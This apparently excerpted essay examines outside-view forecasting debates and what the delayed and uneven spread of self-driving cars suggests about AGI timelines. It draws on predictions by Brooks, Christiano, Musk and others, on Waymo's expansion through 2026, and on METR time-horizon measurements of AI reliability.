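In an October 2005 email discussion (*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*), Yudkowsky (2005) argued that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He thought the method needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, meaning roughly that the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. He thought analogies do not meet this standard, and suspected that people tend to choose them after deciding what the answer should be. Hanson replied that people can do statistics on any set of cases. He warned that leaving out cases because of their effect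 on the result can bias that result, and argued that the inside view is so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

In June 2008 Hanson proposed a reference class for AI, the rare jumps to a faster growth rate that he saw between long periods of steady growth. He thought AI might bring the next jump, after perhaps four earlier ones: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago.

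*Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* (Yudkowsky, 22 June 2008) argues, in MinibearRex's (2012) summary, that two things that look alike may not work the same way, so knowing about one is a poor guide to the other unless they are also similar at a deep level. By this argument, the brains, farms and factories in Hanson's class may have raised growth through different mechanisms, and AI may raise it through yet another. A commenter replied that Yudkowsky's "deep causes" were no more reliable than the analogies he criticised, because nobody had observed them and he could attribute any effect to them.

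In a later post, *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky gives an example of what he calls "reference class tennis". Another writer had grouped the arrival of superintelligent AI with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly come true 0% of the time. Hanson's class suggests that such a change has happened four times. Neither class gives a useful base rate. Hanson's contains only transitions that happened, so it can suggest what a transition is like but not how often people expect one that never comes. The other contains only failed prophecies, and leaves out farming and industry because few people, if any, predicted them.

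A comment on *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*, apparently by Hanson, narrows the disagreement by describing the inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum. Outside views rely on features that have proved useful in many settings, while inside views rely on more specific ideas about how something works. According to the comment, the main issue is how well grounded those specific ideas are.

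The electronics data give each side some support. As Yudkowsky would expect, products that seemed similar did not sell in similar ways. But averaging a few older products, even ones chosen at random, cut the error from 69% to a little over 50%, which fits Hanson's defence of crude methods. That result required 23 products with complete enough records, and forecasters of AGI have no comparable set of records.

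In *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objects to the term "outside view" and lists the methods he has heard people call by that name. Besides reference classes, they include extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to a large group of experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He roughly estimates that only a fifth of uses involve a reference class, and he thinks the other methods benefit from a reputation that reference classes earned. He accepts that each method can be useful, but asks people to name the one they are using. He defines an analogy as something like a reference class with lower standards, since it can have fewer cases and weaker similarities.

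Some readers defended the term "outside view." One argued that the methods on Kokotajlo's list all look for patterns, while inside views look for mechanisms. Another thought that misuse was a reason to ask people what they meant, not to give up the term. Either way, someone who reads that "on the outside view, AGI is far off" needs to know whether the claim rests on a dataset of past technologies or on a feeling that the idea is strange.

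*The outside view isn't magic* suggests that reference classes are mainly useful for exposing an incomplete model or a human bias. This more modest use avoids some of the dispute. For example, Fox's figures showed the textbook team that its plan was missing something, though they didn't identify what.

### A test for any analogy

A forecaster should be able to name the causes that the two cases share. Brain scanning and the genome project, for example, both depend on money, organisation and falling costs. If nobody can name a shared cause, the evidence from electronics suggests that an analogy chosen for its close resemblance may be little better as a guide than one chosen at random from the same field. Even when the cases share a cause, nothing forces the new one to follow the old one. *Technology Forecasting by Analogy-based on Social Network Analysis* (2019) includes this "lack of inherent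 necessity" among the known problems with technology analogies.

A forecaster should also list the causes present in only one of the cases and which way each would push the forecast. Uncertainty about which molecules to record makes a decade look optimistic for brain scanning, while improvements in automation since the genome project make it look more plausible. If most of the differences push in the same direction, the forecaster should move the estimate that way, but if they conflict, a wider range makes more sense.

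The outcome measured in the old case must match the one in the forecast. The genome project took a decade from the start of serious work to the result, which doesn't help predict when serious work on brain scanning will start. Sales figures count a household's second television as well as its first, so they overstate how many households have one. The record at Milford Haven was too short to include the kind of accident that mattered.

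Finally, it helps to ask who chose the analogy, and when. Sandberg chose the genome project after it had succeeded, and a failed project of similar size might not have come to mind so easily. One safeguard is to have several people list cases before anyone works out what they imply, and to keep the cases that count against the forecaster's view. The date matters because a forecaster who already knows how an old case ended can choose it for that outcome. A comparison between AI and self-driving cars is more impressive if someone proposed it before the cars' delays were known.

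## What was forecast for self-driving cars and what happened

Self-driving cars are a good test of forecasting because many people publicly predicted when they would arrive, and most of those dates have now passed. Executives usually named a year. The roboticist Rodney Brooks gave the earliest years he thought developments could happen, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a probability and bet on it.

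### Dated promises and dated doubts

*AGI Has Been Delayed* (Brooks, 2019) quotes a journalist's list of promises by Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, and Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving car project before starting his own company. Brooks added a forecast about Tesla. He had published a longer set of predictions on 1 January 2018, which he reviewed in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026).

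| Forecaster | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2015 | Teslas have "complete autonomy" by 2017 | They did not |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | It had not by May 2019 |
| Musk, 2017 | People can safely sleep in their Teslas in about two years | They could not |
| Musk, 2019 | A million Teslas need no human attention in 2020 | They still needed it |
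| Urmson, some years before 2019 | Driverless cars are so common by 2020 that his son needs no licence | They were not |
| Brooks, 2019 | No Tesla taxis run without a safety driver at the end of 2020 | Correct |
| Brooks, 2018 | Driverless taxis reach 10 major US cities no earlier than 2025 | They did so in 2026 |
| Brooks, 2018 | A driverless taxi picks up and drops off anywhere in its area no earlier than 2032 | San Francisco had something close by 2024 |
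| Brooks, 2018 | A major city bans human drivers from a sizeable area between 2027 and 2031 | No city is close to doing so |

Executives besides Musk gave dates that were wrong. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (2026), Brooks lists twenty predictions by major executives, as they stood in 2017. The deadlines for eighteen of the predictions had passed by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true.

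By 2019 Urmson was saying it would take "30 to 50 years" to integrate driverless cars into ordinary traffic. But a reader who commented on Brooks's 2019 post quoted other interviews in which Urmson still expected small deployments, and tens of thousands of vehicles on the road, within five years. That five-year forecast was also much too optimistic.

Brooks did far better than the executives, but the form of his predictions helped him. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event comes early, so someone who wrote "no earlier than 2100" beside everything would seldom be wrong. He counts 2027, his earliest date for a ban on human drivers, as correct while admitting he was too optimistic. Only one of his 2018 self-driving predictions also had a latest date, 2031 for the same ban, and he now considers it "in grave danger". He gave no probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier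 score for him.

Brooks acknowledges that Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" what he had described in his 2032 prediction, eight years early. He doesn't fully count it, because people at Waymo can advise a car remotely when it is stuck, and because the cars are less flexible than human drivers about where they stop. Yet in 2026 he agreed to count services with remote help when judging another prediction, that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. That was generous, since it made the prediction easier to disprove. If he applied the same standard to the 2032 prediction, remote help would not be a reason to discount the San Francisco service.

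### Christiano's 60%

In April 2016 Christiano gave a 60% probability that people would be able to use self-driving ride services in ten US cities by July 2023. He bet on it at even odds, and then made about a dozen similar bets because nearly everyone he spoke to disagreed with him. He lowered the figure to 50–60% by mid-2017 and to below 50% by 2018. He conceded in July 2023. The first service that might have met the terms was in Phoenix in 2022, and he expected ten cities to take at least a couple more years.

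At even odds, someone who thinks they have a 60% chance of winning expects to gain 20 cents per dollar bet. Christiano wanted to put his view on record and to test a general suspicion that people are too confident about what technology can't do in seven years. He wasn't trying to make much money. He had spent 10 to 20 hours learning about the field and an hour or two on the forecast.

Looking back, he thought the same evidence should have led him to 30–40%. Ten cities is a lot, projects usually take longer than people expect, and experts often know about obstacles that they find hard to explain. But he also thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The Brier scores seem to contradict him:

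| Probability given | Brier score after the "no" | Expected score if 35% was right |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 35% | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.29 |

In the middle column, 10% scores best by a wide margin, but only because the event did not happen, and 0% would have scored even better. The last column gives the average score over many questions for which 35% was the right probability. On that measure, 60% and 10% do equally badly because each is 25 points away from 35%, as Christiano claimed.

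The "no" favours the sceptics, but not by enough to rule out even the original 60%. Suppose a person began by thinking that 60%, 35% and 10% were equally likely to be the right probability. A failure had a 40% chance of happening if 60% was right, a 65% chance if 35% was right, and a 90% chance if 10% was right. After the failure, the person should give 21% to the first, 33% to the second and 46% to the third. If 35% was right, a forecaster who said 35% each time would need about sixty independent questions of this kind to build a lead over one who said 60% that was twice its standard error. Christiano's dozen bets don't help much to distinguish such forecasters because nearly all of them depended on the same event.

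Whether 35% was right depends on how close the world came to a different outcome. Christiano's default guess was that events had gone about as well as he should have expected. On a strict count, the tenth city arrived roughly ten and a half years after his forecast. A forecaster in 2016 who took that wait as the median, and thought there was about a two-in-three chance that the true wait was within a factor of two of it, would have put the probability of ten cities by July 2023 at about 30%. A narrower range would have given a lower probability. This calculation uses hindsight, but it does suggest that a forecast of 10% would have required a good deal of confidence about the timing.

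### When the tenth city arrived

In July 2023 Christiano made a new forecast of when a member of the public would be able to hail a self-driving car in ten of the fifty largest US cities. His median was about two and a half years, or around January 2026. He had first written two years and changed it within a minute, which he mentioned to show that the estimate was unstable. He was also willing to bet at even odds that this level of service would be available by July 2028.

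Waymo had reached only five cities by the end of 2025 (Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta). It then expanded quickly, usually by first inviting people from a waiting list and later letting anyone ride. It had already carried invited riders in Miami, Orlando, Dallas and Houston when it began inviting riders in Nashville in April 2026. In September it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa, bringing the total to 14 cities, according to Compton (2026) in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*.

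Waymo later opened its service to everyone, in Miami and Orlando in April (*Florida's New Way to Ride*, 2026), in Nashville on 25 June (*From the road*, 2026), in Dallas on 4 August and in Houston on 20 August. It did the same in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October, according to another *From the road* post. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) reported that the company had not said when everyone in Denver would be able to ride.

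| What counts as public service | Tenth city reached | Time since July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited riders can use it | By April 2026 | At most 2 years 9 months |
| Anyone can use it, with Orlando counted | 20 August 2026 | 3 years 1 month |
| Anyone can use it, without Orlando | 14 October 2026 | 3 years 3 months |

Whether Orlando counts depends on how city size is measured, because its metropolitan area is among the fifty largest but the population within its city limits is not. By 14 October the answer no longer depends much on such details, because there are ten cities even without Orlando, Austin and Atlanta. In Austin and Atlanta, riders at first had to book through Uber and might get a human driver. The tenth city would be Tampa, which is close to the cutoff. Counting the limited service that Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs in Las Vegas would make some of the dates a few weeks earlier.

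Waymo counts cities more loosely. On 8 July it said anyone could download the app and hail a car in "over 10 cities", although according to its dated announcements Dallas, Houston and San Antonio were still closed to people without an invitation. Readers also disagreed in 2023 about what counted as a public service. When Christiano conceded, one pointed out that another company, Cruise, was already operating in several cities, and another replied that a service with an exclusive waiting list was hardly public.

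The new forecast was three to nine months too early, depending on the definition. That is a good result for a median, which should be too early about half the time, and he would have won the bet on July 2028 with nearly two years to spare. Some of his original bets set a harder test, requiring that the service could handle more than half of each city's commutes. His median for that test was about January 2027, but the service may well take longer to meet it, since Waymo's first zones in Denver and Nashville cover only 60 square miles each.

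### Driverless taxis in late 2026

Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week. This was its busiest month in the state and 50% above September 2025. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, took these figures from the state regulator and noted that weekly rides had grown only about 8% from April to September. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Waymo wanted to reach 1 million rides a week across all its cities by the end of the year.

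In October Waymo had about 4,000 cars. It reportedly planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026, citing the news site Semafor). The industry's history is a reason to discount these plans. Even 20,000 cars would barely amount to the "tens of thousands" that Urmson expected by about 2024.

Tesla is far behind. It started a taxi service in Austin in 2025 with about 30 cars and an employee in the front passenger seat of each. Musk said in October that the Austin fleet would grow to 500 that year, but by November he was talking about doubling the existing fleet. He had also wanted to be in Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but Tesla reached none of them by then. Quartz reported in July 2026 that Tesla had since expanded to more Texas markets and Miami.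 Brooks, who is a severe critic of Tesla but was right about it in 2019, wrote at about the same time that all its taxis had a human driver inside or in a car following them.

Chinese companies, including Baidu, Pony.ai and WeRide, also run driverless taxis. Those services do not affect how these forecasts resolve, because Christiano and Brooks both counted only American cities.

### Why it took so long

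In 2019, Brooks gave the main technical reason for the slow deployment of self-driving cars. A reader had offered him a ride in a Tesla on the motorway to show how far the technology had come. Brooks replied that unusual cases were delaying deployment, and that good average performance doesn't show how a car handles them. Although one car may drive for weeks without meeting a situation it can't handle, a fleet of thousands will meet one every day.

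A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 shows how this can happen even after years of service. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent staff a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them. Stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. The precaution had worked in smaller power cuts, so the problem appeared only when many cars met many dark signals at once.

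It also takes a long time to show that driverless cars are safe, because American roads have only a little over one death per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet with no deaths would need to drive about 250 million miles, over which human drivers would have caused about three, before anyone could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower. Waymo's total passed 270 million miles only in 2026. Companies therefore also rely on injuries, which are more common. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over those miles, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own figures, but if they are even roughly right, the remaining delay is not because the cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

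Cruise, owned by General Motors, closed after losing the trust of regulators. It was the first company to offer a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city, San Francisco. In 2023 a conventional car hit a pedestrian, and a Cruise car then dragged the person for tens of feet. Brooks writes that the company was not entirely open about its safety problems. General Motors suspended the service late that year and closed it in December 2024. The authorities had objected to more than this accident. *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (Los Angeles Times, 2024) also mentions traffic jams and interference with emergency responses. Cruise had been operating in or preparing for several of the cities that Waymo reached only in 2026, so its closure probably delayed the tenth city. Christiano made his two-and-a-half-year forecast shortly before these events.

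Regulators have held back Waymo too, but sometimes only briefly. In July 2026 the company was preparing to drive in San Diego without anyone behind the wheel. California's regulator approved the expansion in mid-August, and the first public riders travelled in September. Waymo also chose to stop using freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and resumed at the end of July. Its weekly rides in California fell during the summer.

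The pandemic interrupted ride services from 2020, and Christiano considered it a major setback. But it can't have caused the earliest forecasts to fail, since Musk's deadlines for 2017 and 2019 had passed before it began.

Cost is harder to judge from outside. A taxi without a driver saves a wage, but Waymo pays remote staff, and pays gig workers about $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of its miles in California had no passenger. Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether the business is profitable. The regulator's data suggest that the cars need help less often than every few miles, which Brooks wrote in January was what people believed. Hubbard reports 4.9 stops for remote help per 1,000 miles, or about one every 200 miles, although this may leave out requests that staff answer without the car stopping.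 The rate did not fall between the second and third quarters, so more driving will require more staff unless the cars improve.

Expansion also takes time because a company whose cars drive well in Phoenix still has to repeat much of its work in the next city. Waymo tested in Denver for a year before it took paying passengers, and began there with dozens of cars.

### Were the experts really so optimistic?

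Christiano disputes the common account that experts were wildly optimistic about self-driving cars, based on his own experience. Almost everyone he talked to thought 50% was too high a probability for self-driving cars in ten cities by July 2023, and the three people he knew who worked on the technology thought that number was crazy. In his view, the impression of optimism comes from vague headlines, Musk, and the large sums investors put in. Investment is weak evidence of confidence, because a 10% chance of a business worth $100 billion can justify paying up to $10 billion for it.

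His bets support part of this without relying on his memory of conversations. The people who took the other side at even odds must have thought the chance was below 50%, or at least acted as if they did. But anyone who shared his 60% estimate had no reason to bet against him, so the bets select for people who disagreed, and three people from the industry are too few to represent it.

Brooks's list of executives is evidence against Christiano's claim, but it is biased too. Executives who need to raise money and recruit engineers have reasons to name early dates, and journalists are more likely to repeat a bold date than a cautious one. Brooks also remembers that many people in 2018 found his predictions very pessimistic. Both accounts could be accurate if the people making public promises were more hopeful than the people Christiano asked in private. A 2016 survey asking engineers for the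 probability of self-driving cars in ten cities by 2023 would be much better evidence than either. Without one, Christiano's claim is plausible for the people he knew, but it doesn't establish what most experts believed.

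## Self-driving cars as evidence about AI in general

Critics of forecasts that AGI will arrive soon often point to the slow arrival of self-driving cars. Companies spent billions of dollars and more than a decade on a task that most teenagers learn within months, so, the critics argue, the rest of human work could take far longer to automate.

### Driving as a lower bound

In 2019 Brooks argued that an AI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive a car, since people can, so AGI can't arrive before machines can drive. He took Urmson's figure of 30 to 50 years for driverless cars, or 2049 to 2069, and concluded that AGI would take at least as long. He thought driving was a "very low bound", so he expected AGI much later.

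Some of the forecasts Brooks was answering were very early. At a 2018 conference on human-level AI, 37% of survey respondents expected it within 5 to 10 years. But Brooks also called the 18 experts in a book by Martin Ford wildly optimistic, and their average date was 2099, thirty years after the end of Urmson's range. Urmson's driving estimate alone doesn't make 2099 look early, so Brooks's criticism depended on his separate belief that AGI is far harder than driving. That belief had led him to answer 2200 in Ford's survey.

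The argument is valid if AGI must be able to drive. Alexander defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, which does not require driving, so AI could meet his definition while people still drove every car.

The date for driving is a bigger problem. Brooks took Urmson's figure as the time until cars can drive anywhere without help. But Urmson also expected small deployments much sooner, so he may have been describing how slowly the cars would spread. In that case, his figure can't set a lower bound on when the capability will arrive. If cars could drive anywhere by 2030 but took until 2060 to replace human drivers, the lower bound for AGI would be 2030.

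Conversely, someone with strong evidence that human-level AI will exist by 2035 should also expect cars that can drive anywhere by then.

### From a demonstration to a product

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, gave a more practical reason to expect delays. Engineers at Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a self-driving truck in 1986. Around 2014, Karpathy took what he remembers as a perfect ride in an early Waymo car, and he thought then that the technology was very close.

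He calls the work that remained a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine of reliability, 99% is two nines, and 99.9% is three. He thinks each nine takes the same amount of work, and that his team at Tesla got through two or three in five years. The second nine prevents 90 failures in every thousand attempts, but the third prevents only nine. Progress can therefore look increasingly slow to outsiders even when the team is working just as hard.

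*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, explains why forecasters discover this work so late. Engineers can't learn how a car handles windblown rubbish until it can stay in its lane, and the car won't drive enough miles to encounter many fire engines until it can handle rubbish. Few people predicted that protesters would disable driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, or that a Cruise car would drive into wet concrete. If each solution reveals another problem, an estimate based on the problems known today will usually be too early. The essay applies this reasoning to AGI and estimates that it is decades away.

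In January 2025, the journalist Timothy B. Lee wrote in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?* (Lee, 2025) that the mood in AI felt a lot like the mood in self-driving in 2018. In May 2018, Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans, and Lee believed at the time that large-scale commercial use was about to begin. In October 2026, Waymo's fleet was about 4,000 cars, less than 7% of the maximum for that order.

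Waymo opened in its tenth city a little over eight years after the minivan announcement. If AI in January 2025 was at the same stage as self-driving in May 2018, as Lee's comparison suggests, it would reach a similar point around 2033. It would then do whole jobs reliably in a few settings but still be absent from most.

### "If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?"

For years, most Americans could reasonably have asked why they had no driverless taxis if AGI was close. Driving seems much easier than doing every office job, so a world close to AGI should probably have had them already.

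How much the missing taxis should change a forecast depends on how surprising they would be in each kind of world. Suppose that in 2023 a person gave a 50% chance to AGI by 2035. They thought driverless taxis would still be rare in 2023 in 70% of the worlds where AGI arrives by 2035, and in 90% of the worlds where it does not. Seeing that taxis were rare, they should have lowered the 50% to

0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.44.

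This is a small change, because twelve years is a long time in AI. In 2011, twelve years before 2023, most researchers did not take the neural networks behind today's AI seriously. A world with AGI in 2035 could easily have had no driverless taxis in 2023. But a person who thought such a world had only a 20% chance of lacking them should have lowered their probability of AGI in 2035 to 18%.

### Reasons to doubt the analogy

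Christiano, who lost his bets on driverless taxis in ten cities, still thought in 2023 that people were concluding too much about AI from the delays in self-driving cars. His first reason was that driving could be as hard for AI as engineering or science, or harder. It feels easy to people because evolution made them excellent at seeing and reacting quickly. AI researchers had known long before 2016 that machines often struggle with what people find effortless, a pattern called Moravec's paradox.

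Driving also depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most minutes behind the wheel are easy, but a driver has to avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones. Christiano thought that in most other jobs, exceptional moments are more often opportunities to do something valuable. He particularly doubted that reliability would hold back software engineering as much as driving, because programmers can test and think about their code before anyone uses it.

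An AI that fails half the time can still save a programmer time if its work can be checked, whereas a taxi that finished only half its trips would be useless. Suppose a programmer would take three hours over a task, an AI gets it right half the time, and the programmer can always tell when it has failed. Trying the AI first then saves time on average if running it and checking the result takes less than an hour and a half.

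The car also limits the size of the AI. Tesla's self-driving chip used about 36 watts in 2023. Over ten hours, that is 0.36 kilowatt-hours, or under 1% of a 55 kilowatt-hour battery. A computer using ten times the power would use over 6% of the battery, and one using a hundred times the power would use about 65%. The software also has to react within a fraction of a second. A language model in a data centre can use far more power and take minutes to answer.

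Patel mentioned two more differences to Karpathy. First, much of the decade went into teaching cars to recognise objects and respond sensibly to unfamiliar situations, and general AI models now have some of that ability from the start. Patel suggested that adapting such a model to a new kind of work might be more like taking a working driverless car to another city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years. Second, serving another customer with a language model costs much less than building another car.

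### Answers to those doubts

Karpathy agreed about the cost of copies and said that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. He was less sure about the free abilities, because language models still make many mistakes and nobody knows exactly where the gaps are. He expected limits on speed and computing power to matter for office work too, once AI did it on a very large scale. He also thought AI would face its own versions of the laws, insurance problems and traffic cones that slowed self-driving cars.

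His main answer was that in many valuable jobs, as in driving, even rare errors can do serious harm. A mistake in production software, unlike one in a hobby project, could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel suggested that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years. A coding system with a similarly low error rate per line of code would make one much sooner, because it writes code constantly. Doctors, pilots and people who run payment systems are in a similar position to drivers, and employers pay them partly to avoid mistakes.

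Checking helps less when the checker can miss problems. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI systems can do, often scores tasks with automatic tests, but code can pass every test and still be too messy or incomplete to use. According to METR's guide, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI performance "drops substantially" when scoring covers the work as a whole.

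Christiano accepted part of this. He thought the gap between "pretty good" and "actually good enough" was much bigger than test results suggest, and expected the same gap throughout machine learning. But he thought the lesson from cars was small, since it wasn't very surprising that something he had given a 60% chance didn't happen. In 2023 he gave about a 30% chance that by July 2033 AI would have as much economic impact as cheap simulations of any human expert. This happened to be close to the probability he thought he should have given driverless taxis.

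One difference he saw was that the people he knew in self-driving thought 30% was too high for the taxis, whereas the AGI researchers he respected most thought 30% was too low for AI by 2033. This is some evidence that AGI will come sooner, but the sample may be skewed, because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to work on it and because he picked the researchers himself.

### Driving compared with other work

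The analogy fits some kinds of work much better than others.

| | Driving | Software | Office work | Robotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of an error | Injury or death | From trivial to a leak of millions of records | Usually a correction, sometimes a lawsuit or a wrong diagnosis | From a broken item to an injury |
| Chance to check first | Seconds at most | Good, with tests and trial releases | Good for a spreadsheet, poor for long-term advice | Limited, though many robots can stop safely |
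| Hardware needed | A car for each ride | Shared data centres | Shared data centres | A machine at each site |
| Regulation | Permits, often state by state | Light, except in fields such as medicine | Licences for law, medicine and auditing | Workplace and product safety rules |
| Speed of updating | Fast to send, slow to prove safe | Minutes to days | Fast for the AI, slow for a firm's procedures | Fast for software, slow for machines |

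Robotics is the closest match to self-driving cars, because a robot also works in real time around people and every site needs its own equipment. Most software is a poor match, because a company can run thousands of tests, release a change to 1% of its users and withdraw it within minutes if something breaks. Software for pacemakers or bank transfers is more like driving.

Even a single office job can include some tasks that are easy to check and others that are not. An accountant can quickly check whether an AI has copied the right figures, but a tax inspector may not discover a bad judgement for years. Checking a long piece of work can also take nearly as long as doing it. Forecasters who predict that AI will do half of office work therefore shouldn't assume that every task will be delayed as self-driving cars were, but there may be such a delay for the last parts of many jobs, which carry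 the most responsibility.

### What METR's time horizons measure

The best-known measure of AI's progress on longer work comes from METR, which measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take skilled people. METR gives the same tasks to an AI, and the AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An AI with a 27-hour horizon has about a 50% chance of success on tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, however long the AI takes.

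*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for publicly available models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and is now doubling about every 3.6 months. These are mostly software tasks, so the figures don't show that AI can do 27 hours of a lawyer's or a nurse's work.

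*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data and found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the 27-hour horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, and at the current rate a factor of 2.3 amounts to about four months of progress. The reanalysis could not test whether stronger people had attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time.

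Equal steps on METR's graph may not be equally hard. Fithian (2026) studied 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the early progress look faster than it was, but it doesn't explain the gains since March 2025, when the horizon was already past 30 minutes.

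Forecasters who know these measurements well have still been surprised. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be 24 hours at the end of 2026. By March, METR's estimate for a new model was already about 12 hours, up from 5, though its 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too low. The prediction now looks fairly close to the 27 hours in November, although the newer tasks are harder.

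The horizons also leave out most work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's tests of such work. In one, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train AI on millions of problems with checkable answers, but training is harder when nobody knows for months whether an answer was good.

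### How long the next nine might take

A 50% chance of success is far below what Karpathy means by reliability. METR doesn't publish a horizon for 99% success, because measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. But the trends for 50% and 80% success are similar, and METR expects higher success rates to follow similar trends.

A simple model connects time horizons with nines. If an AI is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

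P = 2^(−t/H),

where H is its 50% horizon. With a horizon of 27 hours, it would finish 97.5% of one-hour tasks. The table shows how long greater reliability would take if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months.

| Success on one-hour tasks | Horizon needed | Wait from November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 hours | 5 months |
| 99.9% | 693 hours | 17 months |
| 99.99% | 6,931 hours | 29 months |

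Each extra nine of reliability takes about a year. This fits Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same work, but it is much faster than his team's pace of two or three nines in five years.

The model is probably too optimistic about real work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. If mistakes were equally likely in every minute, the agents should have succeeded on 80% of tasks lasting about 50 minutes. But figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that the real 80% horizon was only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 at Google. Agents apparently fail at many short tasks too, perhaps because they misunderstand the request or lack information that a colleague would have. Longer horizons alone won't fix those failures, so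 the next nine of reliability could take much more than a year.

Naam estimates that METR-style horizons for the same models are 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. He inferred the METR-style horizons from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful. He also discusses the objections that some of the real tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has published less data, may be far ahead. Correcting for all this would probably still leave a large gap, of the kind that the history of self-driving cars would lead people to expect.

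### How much of the work still needs people

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by October 2026, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the company's models. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), is named after this unevenness.

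In an earlier report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

By this standard, driverless taxis are much more independent than coding agents. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote help about once every 200 miles, so a five-mile trip would need it about one time in forty. Yet far more people use AI at work than ride in driverless taxis, so independence can't determine how fast every kind of AI spreads. A coding agent that needs a programmer's help can still save half the programmer's day, whereas a car that needs a driver in the seat saves no wages, however rarely the driver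 takes over.

### Which predictions came true

Brooks, Lee and Karpathy did not all make precise predictions, but their arguments suggest several that people can check.

| Prediction from the analogy | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI's successes will stay confined to tasks of a few minutes | Failed |
| Few people will use AI until it is highly reliable | Failed |
| AI will do much worse in real work than in tests | Held |
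| People will still supervise AI that looks independent | Held |
| AGI will arrive after cars that can drive anywhere | Undecided |
| Each extra nine will take as long as the last | Undecided |
| AGI is decades away | Undecided |

The first prediction comes from *The AI Progress Paradox*, which described the successes of 2023 as separate tasks that a person could do in a few minutes, in a single pass. Its author did not expect larger language models alone to go much further. That claim may have been right, since developers have changed their training methods as well as the size of their models, but the forecast based on it was wrong. The essay did warn that AI might master particular tasks unexpectedly quickly.

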